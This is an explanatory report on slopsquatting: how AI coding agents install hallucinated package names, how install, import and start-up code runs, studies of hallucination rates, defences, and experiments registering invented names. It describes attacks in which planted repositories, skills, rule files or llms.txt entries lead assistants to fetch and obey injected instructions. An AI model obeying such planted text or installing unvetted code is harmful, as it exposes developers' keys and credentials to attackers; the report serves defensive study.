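# Install-time sandboxing of Python packages chosen by AI coding agents

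## How a suggested package name becomes running code

Install-time sandboxing tests an unfamiliar package by installing it on an isolated machine and recording which files it touches, which processes it starts and which servers it contacts. The package is then installed on the intended machine only if nothing in that record looks malicious. AI coding agents have given the technique a new use. A coding agent is a language model that works in a loop inside a harness, which is software that lets the model edit files and run commands, including commands that install packages. Models sometimes name a package that does not exist, which researchers call a hallucinated package. Anyone who registers that name on a public registry before the agent tries to install it controls what code the agent receives.

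Suppose a developer asks an agent for a script that reads an unusual file format. Python has no built-in module for the format, so the agent writes code that relies on an outside library and then runs `pip install` followed by the library's name. Pip, Python's standard installer, downloads the package and puts the files where Python can find them, and the agent then runs its script. Nobody has to read the package at any point. Bagmar and Saraf (2026), in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, call this missing check the "install gap" and point out that the agent runs pip with the developer's own permissions and environment. The package's code can therefore open any file the developer can, including private keys, and can read the passwords that many developers keep in environment variables.

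Even before coding agents, developers rarely inspected packages. But Bagmar and Saraf argue that they paused briefly before pressing enter, and might notice a misspelled name then. Whether an agent's user still gets that pause depends on the harness. Of the four harnesses they examined, Claude Code shows a preview of the command and waits for approval. Copilot CLI, Codex CLI and Cursor's command-line agent run commands immediately if the user starts them with the flags that turn approval off. None of the four automatically looked up a package's name, version or source before installing it.

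### PyPI publishes first and moderates afterwards

By default, pip looks for packages on the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public registry that the Python Software Foundation runs. Almost anyone can publish there. Under PyPI's *Terms of Service* (2025), uploaders must provide a valid email address and a username, but not a real name, and are solely responsible for the content. Publishers have needed two-factor authentication since the start of 2024, and the registry now rejects disposable email addresses, according to PyPI's *Checking email reputation, and allowing Outlook again* (2026). These measures apply to accounts, but nobody examines a new project's code before it goes live, as Churilov notes in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026). Review would be hard to staff because PyPI receives 700 to 800 new projects a day, according to its *Incident Report* (2026).

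Moderation therefore happens after publication. Users and security researchers report suspicious projects, and an administrator can place a project in quarantine, which PyPI's *Project Quarantine* (2024) describes. A quarantined project disappears from the index that pip reads, so pip can no longer install it, and its owner can no longer change it. Administrators can later restore or delete the project, and they often bar anyone from reusing a deleted name. Reports from trusted researchers can now trigger quarantine automatically.

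When attackers published malicious releases of litellm, a popular library for calling language models, in March 2026, PyPI quarantined the project 2 hours and 32 minutes after the upload. Users downloaded the bad versions more than 119,000 times in that window. A newly registered package has fewer people watching it than one with millions of users. *An Empirical Study of Malicious Code In PyPI Ecosystem* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found that 28% of the malicious packages whose download records it traced were discovered more than two months after release. Its data predate the quarantine system, so the delays may be shorter now. But the workload has grown. Python's security developer, Seth Larson, counted 60% more malware published on and removed from PyPI over the past year, according to Slashdot's *Python's CVEs Triple. Anthropic Funds a New Security Developer* (2026).

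### Source distributions and wheels

The word "package" has two meanings in Python, which agents can confuse. The Python Packaging Authority (PyPA), which maintains pip, uses "distribution package" for the versioned archive that people download and install, and "import package" for what a program loads. The two can have different names. For example, programs load `sklearn`, but the archive that provides it is `scikit-learn`. An obsolete placeholder named `sklearn` still received about 1.7 million downloads in a month, which Bagmar and Saraf attribute to developers who meant to install `scikit-learn`.

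Archives come in two formats. A wheel, as PyPA's *Package Formats* explains, is a ZIP file that holds exactly the files to copy onto the machine, with a list of those files and their hashes (short fingerprints that change if the content changes). A source distribution holds the project's source code, which pip must turn into a wheel before installing it. To do this, pip runs a build program that the source distribution specifies. For a package written partly in C, the build program compiles the C code, but it can also do anything else its author wrote into it.

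PyPA's *pip install* divides an installation into four stages. pip reads the request, works out which other packages the requested one depends on, builds wheels from any source distributions, and copies everything into place. A package's own code can run as early as the second stage, before pip has determined what to install. For projects that use the older build script, `setup.py`, PyPA has documented that pip runs the script once while gathering dependencies and again to build the wheel. Zahlman, in *Python packaging*, warns that merely downloading a source distribution with pip, to inspect it before installing, can also trigger a build.

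Installing a wheel is much safer than building a source distribution. The installer copies files from the archive to disk, and Veracode's *Python Package Installation Attacks* confirms that no code from the wheel runs in the process. However, a wheel can require another package that exists only as a source distribution, and pip will then build that package, which can run arbitrary code.

Publishers decide which format pip uses, because pip installs from the source distribution when it finds no suitable wheel. Attackers have taken advantage of this. Guo and colleagues found that installs from source made up about three quarters of the malicious package downloads they counted, mainly because most of those packages offered no wheel. Users can refuse source distributions with the option `--only-binary :all:`, but then they can't install packages that have no wheel. PyPA's *Secure installs* states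 that, by default, pip "involves running arbitrary code from distributions". In July 2026, npm, the equivalent tool for JavaScript, stopped running packages' install scripts by default. Its version 12 runs them only if the project has approved them, as Trent (2026) reports in *npm, PyPI, and Registry Changes You Should Actually Use in 2026*.

### Install time, import time and run time

Code in a package can run at install time, import time or run time. Install-time code runs when pip builds a source distribution, as just described. In the typical case that Guo and colleagues give, the attacker rewrites the installation routine in `setup.py` so that the build also collects information from the machine and sends it out. Import-time code sits at the top level of a module, and Python executes it when a program imports that module. Run-time code sits inside a function and runs only when a program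 calls that function. Of the 846 malicious packages that Guo and colleagues sorted this way, 580 acted at install time.

With a coding agent, all three can happen within seconds of each other. Agents tend to test what they have just set up, and users ask them to. In Bagmar and Saraf's experiments, the agent's standard instructions were to install the dependencies and then verify the setup by importing the main module.

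An installed package can run code before any program imports it. When Python starts, it searches the directory of installed packages for `.pth` configuration files and executes any line in them that begins with "import". According to Python's manual page *site*, these lines run at every start-up, whether or not the program uses the package. Python 3.15 has begun to phase out these lines in favour of new `.start` files, which also run code at start-up.

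The litellm attack relied on this feature. FutureSearch (2026) found a malicious `.pth` file in version 1.82.8, and the analysis that Willison (2026) quotes shows that the archive was a wheel. The next Python program to run on the machine would set off the malware. According to PyPI's own report, the malware "ran on install". The difference matters little to a victim, but a sandbox that stops recording when pip finishes would have logged one more file and no theft of credentials.

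| Moment | What sets the code off | Does a sandbox that only runs `pip install` record it? |
|---|---|---|
| Install time | pip builds a source distribution | Yes |
| Python start-up | Any Python program starts in that environment | Only if the sandbox starts Python again after the install |
| Import time | A program loads the package | No, unless the sandbox also imports the package |
| Run time | A program calls the function that holds the code | No, unless the sandbox also calls that function |

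Strictly speaking, an install-time sandbox covers only the top row. Many real systems also import the package, so it is worth checking which of these steps the sandbox performed in any published result.

### Watching a package and confining it

People use "sandbox" for two different safeguards. A behavioural sandbox runs the package on an isolated machine to observe what it does and judge whether it is malicious. A package that passes then moves to the developer's machine, where it has the same access as any other. A containment sandbox keeps the package in the isolated environment permanently, or at least restricts its access to files and the network while it runs there, so nobody needs to decide whether it is malicious.

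Observation fails when a package does nothing suspicious during the test and something harmful later. Containment does not depend on timing. A limit on which servers a program may contact, for example, applies equally at install, import and run time. But containment fails when the environment holds something worth stealing, which is hard to avoid with a coding agent because the agent needs the developer's source code and often the network as well.

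Isolation and observation are often used together. Callum McMahon, who reported the litellm malware to PyPI, had the AI model Claude download the suspect wheel into a Docker container, an isolated environment on the same computer, and search the archive there. The container protected McMahon's machine, and reading the file was enough to identify the malware without running it. Install-time sandboxing as a safeguard for agents is a form of observation, because it isolates the package during the test and then releases it.

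### Static analysis, false alarms and misses

The analysis in McMahon's container was static, meaning that it judged the package by reading its code without running it. Static analysis covers more code than a behavioural sandbox because it can inspect every file in the archive, including functions that no test would have called. It is weaker against code that is not in the archive or that the author has disguised. Guo and colleagues found that the malicious part of a PyPI package never exceeded 115 lines, which they attribute to more complex malware being kept on a server until the package downloads it. Static analysis can find the instruction to download, but somebody has to let the download happen to learn what arrives.

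Two rates describe any detector's errors. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless packages it flags as malicious, and the miss rate is the share of malicious packages it passes as harmless. Suppose a detector examines 750 new projects, about one day's worth on PyPI, and 10 of them are malicious (an illustrative figure). With a miss rate of 10%, it catches 9 of the 10. With a false alarm rate of 5%, it also flags 37 of the 740 harmless projects. Only 9 of its 46 alarms, about one in five, are then genuine, because harmless projects so heavily outnumber malicious ones.

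In 2023, Guo and colleagues tested eight scanners on 1,556 malicious and 549 harmless packages, and the scanners did far worse than this imaginary one. Bandit4Mal, which matches code against suspicious patterns, flagged 86% of the harmless packages. At that rate, the example would produce 636 false alarms alongside its 10 malicious projects. Guo and colleagues attribute the false alarms to the fact that ordinary packages also open network connections and write files, so rules of this kind cannot tell them from malicious ones. VirusTotal, a service that checks files against known malware, missed 54% of the malicious packages.

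For a coding agent, a miss does more harm than a false alarm. A miss puts hostile code within reach of the developer's credentials, while a false alarm denies the agent a library it could have used, so a person has to step in or the agent has to find another way. But developers will soon switch off a gate that stops work many times a day for no reason, so a gate with a low miss rate and a high false alarm rate may not protect anybody for long.

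### Three ways to exploit a package name

Slopsquatting means registering a hallucinated package name so that people or agents who follow a model's suggestion install the registrant's code. In Churilov's account, the attacker puts programming questions to one or more models, collects the names of nonexistent packages from the answers, and uploads a malicious package under each name. Later, a developer asks a similar question, the model produces the same name, pip installs the attacker's package, and its code runs. The attacker never has to contact the victim or break into anything. Uploading is free, and Churilov estimates that a search as large as the study's own would cost about $1,160 in model fees.

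Typosquatting is an older attack in which someone registers a misspelling of a real package's name and waits for a person to mistype it. For example, PyPI has a package called `tdqm`, a misspelling of the progress-bar library `tqdm`, and Bagmar and Saraf found `tdqm` in more than 960 public lists of project requirements. Defenders can look for names that closely resemble those of popular packages, but this helps less with hallucinated names, which may sound right for the task without resembling any existing package.

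In a dependency confusion attack, the requested package name is correct, but pip installs an attacker's package of the same name. Companies often keep internal packages on a private server and tell pip to search that server in addition to PyPI. pip gives neither location priority and takes the best match from both, normally the highest version number. An attacker who learns the name of an internal package can therefore publish a package on PyPI with the same name and a higher version number, and pip will choose the attacker's. PyPA's manual warns that using the extra-index option for private packages is unsafe for this reason. Bagmar and Saraf describe the best-known Python case, in which a public package took the name `torchtriton`, an internal dependency of the machine-learning library PyTorch, and stole SSH keys and environment variables from people who ran the standard install. Slopsquatting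 differs in that the requested name never belonged to a genuine package.

### An invented name before and after registration

A hallucinated name may or may not be registered on PyPI. If it isn't, pip finds no matching package and the install fails with an error. Pip downloads no code, so there is nothing to sandbox or scan. The agent has to try something else, which wastes some time but does no other harm.

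Once somebody has registered the name and uploaded a file, the same command succeeds. Pip's output doesn't show that a model made up the name before anyone wrote the package. Whether the install does harm now depends on what the package contains, so this is the first point at which a sandbox can help. The registrant may be an attacker, but may just as well be a researcher who wants to count the downloads or a developer who liked the name.

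A test result applies only to the archive tested, not to the package name. When a request does not specify a version, pip installs the latest stable one that fits, so the owner of a harmless package can later release a harmful version under the same name. Pip's hash-checking mode can tie an installation to the file that passed the test, because it refuses any archive whose hash is not on a list the user supplies.

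Whether a suggested name can be installed also depends on when the agent asks for it. Churilov checked invented names against the live registry in November 2026, more than six months after the models had produced them. A package that existed by then might have been there all along, in which case the model had made no mistake, or somebody might have created it since. The study therefore compared the date of each package's first upload with the time the model wrote the name, and counted the name as hallucinated if the package came later. When PyPI quarantines or removes a malicious project, pip finds nothing to install under that name, and the next agent that asks for it gets an error again.

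## How often models invent package names, and who registers them

An attacker profits from slopsquatting only if models keep inventing the same names and nobody else registers them first. Researchers have often measured how many package names models invent but have rarely tracked what happened to the names afterwards.

### The 2024 baseline

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) is the study that later work uses for comparison. The researchers gave 16 models coding questions in Python and JavaScript and collected 576,000 answers. About half of the questions came from Stack Overflow, and a language model wrote the rest from descriptions of popular packages. Only 7% of the output contained an install command. To find the other packages an answer relied on, the researchers asked the same model which packages its code needed and, separately, which packages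 would suit the original task. They counted a name as hallucinated if it was missing from the registry's January 2024 package list.

The models named 2.23 million packages, of which 19.7% did not exist. Without repeats, there were 205,474 invented names. The commercial models, all versions of OpenAI's GPT, invented 5.2% of their package names on average, while the open models, which anyone can download and run, invented 21.7%. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, 3.59%. These rates depend heavily on which questions researchers ask and how they extract the names. In an earlier blog post, the security researcher Bar Lanyado reported rates of 24.2% for GPT-3.5 and 22.2% for GPT-4, while Spracklen and colleagues measured 5.76% and 4.05%. *Importing Phantoms* (2025) later covered more programming languages and found that the rate also varies with a model's size and benchmark scores.

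An invented package name is of little use to an attacker if the model never repeats it. Spracklen and colleagues therefore took 500 questions that had produced a hallucinated name and asked each one ten more times. The same name came back every time in 43% of cases and never came back in 39%. An attacker can find the names that recur reliably by repeating the questions.

Of the invented names, 81% each came from only one of the 16 models. Few of the invented Python names looked like typing errors, as only 13.4% were within two characters of a real package's name and 48.6% were at least six characters away. Some errors came from confusing languages, with 8.7% of the invented Python names belonging to real JavaScript packages.

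### Five models in 2026

In April 2026, Churilov put the same questions to five newer models, released between October 2025 and March 2026. Each model answered each question once, for a total of 199,840 answers. Churilov took package names from install commands and import statements and looked up each one in the live registries on November 7 and 8, using two independent methods for each registry. A name counted as absent only if both methods failed to find it in two rounds at least 12 hours apart.

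The models invented between 3.63% and 5.02% of the package names in their answers. The table also gives the share of Python answers that contained at least one invented name, which is a closer measure of a user's risk per request.

| Model | Python names | JavaScript names | All names | Python answers with an invented name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.38% | 2.04% | 3.63% | 4.15% |
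| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.13% | 1.67% | 4.09% | 5.11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.64% | 2.74% | 4.77% | 5.88% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.51% | 2.93% | 4.80% | 4.68% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.95% | 2.67% | 5.02% | 3.85% |

Between one in 26 and one in 17 Python answers contained an invented name, depending on the model. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate per name but the lowest per answer, mainly because it refused or returned no usable code for 31.5% of the questions, and those responses couldn't contain an invented package.

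The best model of 2026 did no better than GPT-4 Turbo had two years earlier. The large improvement was among open models. DeepSeek V3.2, the only one in the group, invented package names about as often as its commercial competitors. Churilov limits this finding to leading models. Small open models that people run on their own computers still do much worse, as the comparison of defences below shows.

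All five models invented more names for Python than for JavaScript, whereas the 2024 models did the opposite. Churilov suggests that Python's less regular naming gives a model more ways to form a plausible but wrong name. A difference in method may also have contributed. Spracklen and colleagues asked the models for package names, but Churilov read many of them from import statements, where the name may differ from the package's, as with `sklearn`. Churilov removed such mismatches with a public table of about 1,157 import names, but rarer ones stayed in the count, which would raise only the Python rate.

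### The figures that version 4 replaced

The first three versions of this study reported rates of 4.62–6.10% and 127 names that all five models invented, 53 of which an attacker could still register. A talk listing from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF, 2026) repeats all of these numbers, but Churilov withdrew them in version 4, published in November 2026.

The earlier versions compared names with package lists from 2025, so they counted packages published between the date of the list and the experiment as inventions. They also treated the import names of real packages as package names, so correct code could be counted as a hallucination. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the corrections cut the count from 1,394 to 1,098. Of the 296 mentions removed, 189 were import names of real packages, 51 referred to packages that already existed, 44 were names that no registry would accept, 11 were impossible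 to settle, and one was a spelling variant.

The number of shared names fell to 104. Of the PyPI names on the old list, 26 had come only from correct import statements. The figure of 127 was wrong even by the study's earlier method, which gave 139 on the stored data. The figure of 53 has no replacement. PyPI's security team had reported that 41 names on the old list were open to registration but had not said which ones, and the list has since changed.

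### Names that all five models invent

Of the 104 shared names, 88 belong to PyPI and 16 to npm, the JavaScript registry. They make up under 5% of the 2,282 different names the models invented, but about 42% of all mentions of invented names (2,699 of 6,363, the sum of Churilov's counts for the five models). An attacker who registered a few of these names would reach users of four AI companies at once.

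These names also look more like misspellings than the 2024 names did. Of the 88 on PyPI, 49 differ by a single character from a registered package. A filter for near-misspellings would have a better chance of catching them, but PyPI now has about 857,000 names, so closeness to an existing package means less than it used to. Churilov first counted names within two characters of a registered package, but dropped that measure because 81 of the 104 qualified.

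Churilov offers two explanations for why models invent the same names. Tutorials and forum posts often refer to a package by an informal name, and AI companies all train on much the same public text. Models may also extend a naming convention to packages that don't follow it. If either explanation is right, one company cannot stop other models from suggesting a shared name by improving its own. The overlap was largest between DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, which shared 344 (34%) of the 1,005 different names they invented. The average pair of models shared 22%.

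### Who registered the names

An accident let Churilov test whether publishing invented names leads people to register them. On April 29, 2026, Churilov sent the list of shared names privately to PyPI's security team and to Socket, a security company. The next day the list went into the study's public code repository by mistake, and it stayed there until November 7. The other invented names never became public. Churilov wrote down how to compare the two groups before checking which names people had since registered.

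| Group | Names | Registered within about six months |
|---|---|---|
| On the exposed list | 104 | 1 (1.0%) |
| Never published | 2,178 | 24 (1.1%) |
| All invented names | 2,282 | 25 (1.1%) |
| PyPI names only | 1,746 | 22 (1.3%) |

The main test compared the exposed names with similar ones that four of the five models had invented. None of the 87 exposed names in this comparison had been registered, while 2 of the 101 others had. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in registration rates runs from 6.9 percentage points lower for the exposed names to 2.5 points higher.

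This is weak evidence that publication is harmless. With groups of this size, the study could reliably detect only a large effect, such as a rise from 1% to about 10.5%. The list may also have had few readers, since Churilov knows of 20 downloads from an open archive and one public copy of the repository. A list that circulated widely among attackers might have a different effect.

Only one of the 25 registrations is known to have carried malware. It was on npm, which removed it. Another was an empty placeholder that its publisher described as a name reservation. Churilov examined the archive of the only registered name from the exposed list and found no code in it. For the other 22 packages, Churilov read only the registry's metadata. The study identifies no PyPI registration as malicious, but it can't show that they are harmless, because at least 20 of the 22 PyPI registrations are among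 the packages whose contents Churilov didn't inspect.

When PyPI removes a malicious package, the creation date disappears with it, and Churilov classed such names as unknown. An invented name that an attacker registered in May and PyPI removed in June would therefore be missing from the 22. In correcting the earlier versions, Churilov also dropped 84 PyPI names because their packages already existed when the models suggested them, although the older list had not contained them. Some may be useful new packages that the models knew about, while others may be names that earlier models invented and somebody had already registered. The study did not separate the two.

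At least 23 of the names that the models suggested had previously hosted malware, 13 on npm and 10 on PyPI. Churilov calls such names natural targets because models keep suggesting them after the registries have removed the malware. That risk looks small at present for the 13 npm names, because npm holds them with placeholder packages. Churilov does not report whether PyPI has blocked reuse of the 10 names there.

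A model can also suggest a name that has belonged to an unrelated package for years. In *Slopsquatting*, Schipper (2026) looked up four names that a research paper had given as examples of model inventions and found all four on PyPI. One was `tabula`, which a model may suggest for extracting tables from PDF files. That package formats text tables and was last released in 2012; the PDF tool is `tabula-py`. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) found that half of the hallucinated names from small local models already existed on PyPI, as low-quality packages or lookalikes. Churilov's definition of a hallucinated package excludes these cases, but the agent still installs code that nobody intended it to install.

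### Single answers and working agents

Churilov's rates are for models answering a single question from memory. The two Claude models ran without extended thinking, and GPT-5.4-mini ran at its lowest reasoning setting to save money. None of the models could search PyPI, run pip and read the error, or correct itself. An agent can do all of these, so it may drop many invented names, but only while those names are unregistered.

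Spracklen and colleagues released the questions in January 2025, and companies may have trained later models on them, which would make the measured rates too low. Questions written by a language model produced about twice as many invented names as those from Stack Overflow, so the result depends on how closely either set resembles real work. Because Churilov took one answer per question, the study does not show whether the 2026 models repeat an invention as reliably as the 2024 models did. AI companies have since replaced these models, and DeepSeek's service was already returning the identifier of a newer version during the experiment.

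Several later studies do test agents, but most measure what an attacker can make an agent do. In *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (2026), the attacker alters the project instructions that an agent reads. In *Harmless Yet Harmful* (2026), innocent-looking instructions led Claude Code and two other harnesses to install invented packages. Agents also invent the names of code repositories and add-on skills, according to *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026). These studies show that attackers can steer agents, but they do not measure how often an agent invents package names when nobody is trying to mislead it.

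Park's *Slopsquatting* evaluates agents that reason and search the web, which is closer to the ordinary case. TrendAI, the company behind that research, says in its summary, also titled *Slopsquatting*, that these abilities catch invented names that a model alone cannot check. There still seems to be no study of agents as large as Churilov's that also records when each name was registered.

Package registries may hold better data than any experiment, because they log requests for packages that don't exist. Those logs would show which missing names people and agents actually try to install, and they would be just as useful to an attacker. *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (2025) recounts how a conversation with Seth Larson about these logs led to the word "slopsquatting".

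### Preventing the invention

Spracklen and colleagues retrained a DeepSeek model on answers without hallucinated packages, and its hallucination rate fell from 16.1% to 2.7%. But the share of problems it solved on HumanEval, a standard programming test, also fell, from 51.4% to 25.3%. Two papers from 2026 instead change how the model produces an answer, without retraining it.

*Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (Djire, Barr and colleagues, 2026) compares seven such defences on eight small open models and four programming languages. Without any defence, an average of 29.7% of the packages the models recommended did not exist. The best defence on average was retrieval, which reduced this to 18.1% by searching the registry for packages relevant to the task and adding them to the prompt. For Python, retrieval lowered the rate for all eight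 models, by an average of 10.7 percentage points. For JavaScript, it raised the rate for seven of the eight, which Djire and colleagues think may be due to how they indexed or searched npm.

Two simpler methods each lowered the average to 25.6%. In one, the model reviews and revises its own list. In the other, it always chooses the most likely next piece of text instead of sampling at random. Three other, more elaborate methods, which adjust the model's choices by contrasting different sets of its predictions, did not lower the average.

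The ranking changed when the researchers put a fabricated package name into the request and told the model to use it. Without a defence, Google's Gemma 4B produced nonexistent Python packages 77.2% of the time, compared with 12.1% for normal requests. Retrieval cut the rate under attack to 11.4%. Methods that only changed the model's word selection gave little reliable protection because none of them checks whether a package exists.

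Djire and colleagues also found an error in earlier measurements. Modules that come with Python, such as `os` and `math`, are not on PyPI, so a simple comparison with the registry counts them as invented. In their tests, this raised the measured rate of invented Python packages by up to 9.4 percentage points. Churilov looked for the same error in the 2026 data and found none.

*PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes it impossible for a model to write an install command with a package name that isn't on a list of 706,618 PyPI packages. A language model writes in tokens, which are short pieces of text, and at each step it gives every possible next token a score that determines its probability. Once the model has written `pip install` in a block of code, PackMonitor allows only tokens that could still lead to a listed name. It sets the score of every other token to minus infinity,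 which makes its probability zero. If the list held only `numpy` and `numba`, a model that had written `num` could continue only with `py` or `ba`, and could not end the name before then.

Liu and colleagues tested PackMonitor on five open models from 2023 and 2024. Without it, the models hallucinated 3.3% to 8.4% of the packages they recommended. PackMonitor reduced this to zero for all five. Answers took 7–28% longer, and HumanEval scores stayed the same. The zero follows from PackMonitor's design, so the test mainly confirms that the software works. Liu and colleagues tested `pip install` commands in chat answers, but not agents or the requirements files where many projects list their packages.

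When a model starts to write an invented name, the method also forces it to finish with the name of a package that exists. Where the install would have failed harmlessly, pip now installs that package, which could be a lookalike. Liu and colleagues counted whether each name was on the list, not whether it was the package the task needed.

Neither paper's defence can recognise an attacker's package once it is in the registry. Djire and colleagues count any name in their registry snapshot of March 4, 2026 as valid, and a retrieval system that searches a current index could even recommend the malicious package. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025) call this "the illusion of verification" in *Package Hallucinations*, and add that an attacker can also supply convincing documentation and a matching code repository. PackMonitor would exclude a malicious package registered after its list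 was made, but it would also exclude every legitimate package published since then. Liu and colleagues recommend updating the list regularly, but each update would admit any invented names that attackers had registered since the last one, unless PyPI had already removed them.

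## Invented names that people and agents did install

Since early 2024, several researchers have tested whether anyone would install a package with an invented name. Counting such names in model answers does not show this, so the researchers registered names themselves and recorded who fetched what they had put there. Bar Lanyado's test package was on PyPI and Charlie Eriksen's was on npm. The HalluSquatting study used code repositories and add-on skills for agents instead of packages. A 2026 investigation of company websites found unclaimed names in six package registries, including PyPI.

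### An empty package on PyPI

In *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, Lanyado asked four models how-to questions about five programming languages. GPT-4, not GPT-3.5, had the higher of the two hallucination rates quoted earlier from this survey. One of the Python packages in the answers, `huggingface-cli`, did not exist.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, offers a tool called `huggingface-cli`, but, as *Hallucination Creates Security Holes* points out, users install it with a command other than `pip install huggingface-cli`. Someone who knew the tool could guess the wrong package name without any help from a model.

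Lanyado uploaded an empty package under that name in January 2024, according to Willison (2024), in a link post also titled *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*. It received more than 30,000 downloads in three months. Security scanners download new packages automatically, so Lanyado also uploaded a dummy package with a meaningless name to estimate how much of the traffic came from them. Lanyado calls the 30,000 downloads "authentic". The AI Incident Database's *Bar Lanyado* page gives a figure of more than 15,000. The counts may differ because they were taken on different dates or because automated traffic was subtracted differently.

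Both figures count downloads, and a company's build system can download the same package every time it runs, so neither shows how many people installed it. Lanyado also searched GitHub and found that several large companies used or recommended the package. For example, the README of an Alibaba research repository included instructions for installing it. Anyone who followed them got Lanyado's package, even if they had never asked a model for help. The experiment therefore shows that a wrong name can attract thousands of installs once it circulates, but not how many of those installs began with a model's mistake. Coding agents probably made few of the installs, since they were still rare in early 2024.

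Lanyado also found that attackers cannot claim every invented name. The registry for .NET packages reserves prefixes such as Microsoft and Google. Go has no central registry, and many of the invented Go names pointed to accounts or domains that somebody already owned.

### A name that spread through agent instructions

Eriksen, who works for the security company Aikido, traced an invented name from its first appearance to its first downloads. The name was for a JavaScript package and was used in an `npx` command. If a package isn't already on the machine, `npx` downloads it from npm and then runs its program immediately.

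*npx Confusion* recounts that in July 2025 Eriksen came across an ordinary documentation error. The instructions for MikroORM, a database library, included an npx command for a package that nobody had published. Eriksen then looked for other such commands, first in npm packages and later on GitHub, and the name `react-codeshift` kept coming up.

Eriksen concludes in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* that a language model blended the names of two real tools for rewriting code, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`. The invented name first appeared on October 17, 2025, when someone added 47 model-written skills to a public GitHub repository. Skills are instruction files that tell an agent how to do a particular kind of task. At least two of them contained the command, and Eriksen saw no sign that a person had reviewed them.

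Other people then copied the files. About 100 copies kept the original folder path, one user put the skill into more than 30 repositories, and somebody translated it into Japanese. Eriksen registered the name and published an empty package on January 14, 2026. By then, 237 repositories, none of them a major project, referred to the name.

The package had about 74 downloads on the first day and then 4, 1, 3, 1 and 3 on the next five. Eriksen reports that an unused npm package normally gets 60 to 100 downloads on its first day, from scanners and from servers that copy the registry, and none after that. Eriksen therefore attributes the 12 later downloads to agents following the skill files. That is plausible, because the files exist to instruct agents, but the count would also include any person who typed the command. Eriksen also writes that agents were executing the package, but it was empty,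 so the figures show only that something downloaded it.

The 237 repositories led to between two and three downloads a day, while `huggingface-cli` got hundreds. Most of the repositories were copies of one project, and many may have belonged to people who never used the skill. The number of places a wrong name appears is therefore a poor guide to how often anyone installs it.

npx does ask for confirmation before it installs a package. But the prompt doesn't indicate whether the package is genuine, and Eriksen expects agents and most people to approve it without checking.

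### HalluSquatting: repositories and skills

*Beware of Agentic Botnets* (July 2026) applies the same idea to other things that agents fetch and calls the attack HalluSquatting, short for "adversarial hallucination squatting". None of its tests involved PyPI packages.

The invented names in this study came from incomplete requests. A project's GitHub address contains its owner's name, which users often leave out when they ask an assistant to fetch the project. The model then fills in the owner from memory. For recent projects trending on GitHub, models invented the owner in 92% of cases. Models also invented the names of skills on ClawHub, a public marketplace for agent skills.

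The researchers registered some of these names themselves and placed instructions for an AI assistant there. The assistant read the instructions and did the damage with its own tools, so no malicious package was involved.

The researchers ran eight tests on coding assistants, with 20 trials in each. The number of trials in which the assistant fetched the planted repository ranged from 7 (Cursor and Copilot Chat) to all 20 (Windsurf). In 4 to 13 trials per test, it also followed the instructions. The researchers then asked three general-purpose assistants, OpenClaw, ZeroClaw and NanoClaw, to install skills, with ten trials per test. The attack worked in 40% to 100% of trials. Ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate as low as 69%, so small differences between these assistants mean little.

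Every request came from the researchers, so the study measures what assistants do when someone has prepared an attack. It doesn't show that any outside user fetched a planted resource. The researchers told the affected companies before publishing. Newer models have been released since the tests.

### Wrong names in companies' own documentation

Many company websites now publish a text file called llms.txt, which describes the site's contents for AI agents and often includes instructions for installing the company's software. The format is an informal convention, but in May 2026 Google added a check for it to Lighthouse, its tool for auditing websites.

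In August 2026, the researcher Alon Hertz reported that some of these files send agents to packages and web addresses that nobody owns. The fullest account is in a Japanese trade-press article, *AIエージェント向け「llms.txt」にサプライチェーンリスク* (三村, 2026). Hertz looked at about 15,000 companies and collected 8,565 files from 6,214 live domains. The files' installation and setup instructions contained more than 237 package names, domains and subdomains that anyone could have claimed. These came from 120 sites, or about 2% of the domains, according to TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code*.

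Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* reports that the package names belonged to six registries, including PyPI and npm. The total of 237 includes both packages and web addresses, so it does not show how many of the names were on PyPI.

Many of the names were probably not hallucinations. TechRadar lists human error, copying mistakes, renamed or abandoned packages, and documentation made up by a model as possible causes. An agent that follows such documentation installs a package named on the company's own website, not one the agent invented, but a stranger still controls the code installed on the owner's machine.

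Hertz registered some of the free names and published packages under them that did nothing except report each installation. The first report arrived within four minutes, from what Hertz identified as the network of a Fortune 500 company, and one from a second such company followed within an hour. TechRadar mentions "a few dozen more". Hertz has not named the companies, because they were still fixing the problem, so outsiders cannot check the identification.

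These reports are better evidence than download counts because code in the packages must have run to send them. They don't prove that an agent was responsible in each case, since a security scanner on a company's network could have run the package, or a person could have copied the command from the website.

Hertz also ran controlled tests with five model configurations and two command-line agents. Some of the agents received a task that mentioned only a vendor's name, found the vendor's documentation on their own, and installed a package the vendor did not own. TechRadar names Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Nous Research's Hermes among the agents that installed the test packages.

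### Exposure and malicious use

Lanyado, Eriksen and Hertz all registered previously unclaimed package names and found that people or machines installed the packages. They published nothing harmful, so their results show that installers are exposed to attack but not that anyone has used such names maliciously.

Hertz found one name that a third party had already registered. Documentation for Clerk, a login service, could lead an agent to an npm package with the same name as a command in one of Clerk's tools. 三村 reports that the third party's package sent information about the machine to an outside server. Clerk has since changed its documentation to name the correct package explicitly.

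OSV's *MAL-2026-11069* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities and malicious packages, appears to describe the same package. The entry dates from July 24, about a month before the press reported Hertz's findings. The package had no working code, and the main file it declared was missing, but it had scripts that ran before and after installation and contacted the outside server. Mondoo, a security company that republishes the entry, adds that the scripts sent the user's name, the computer's name, the current folder and the time.

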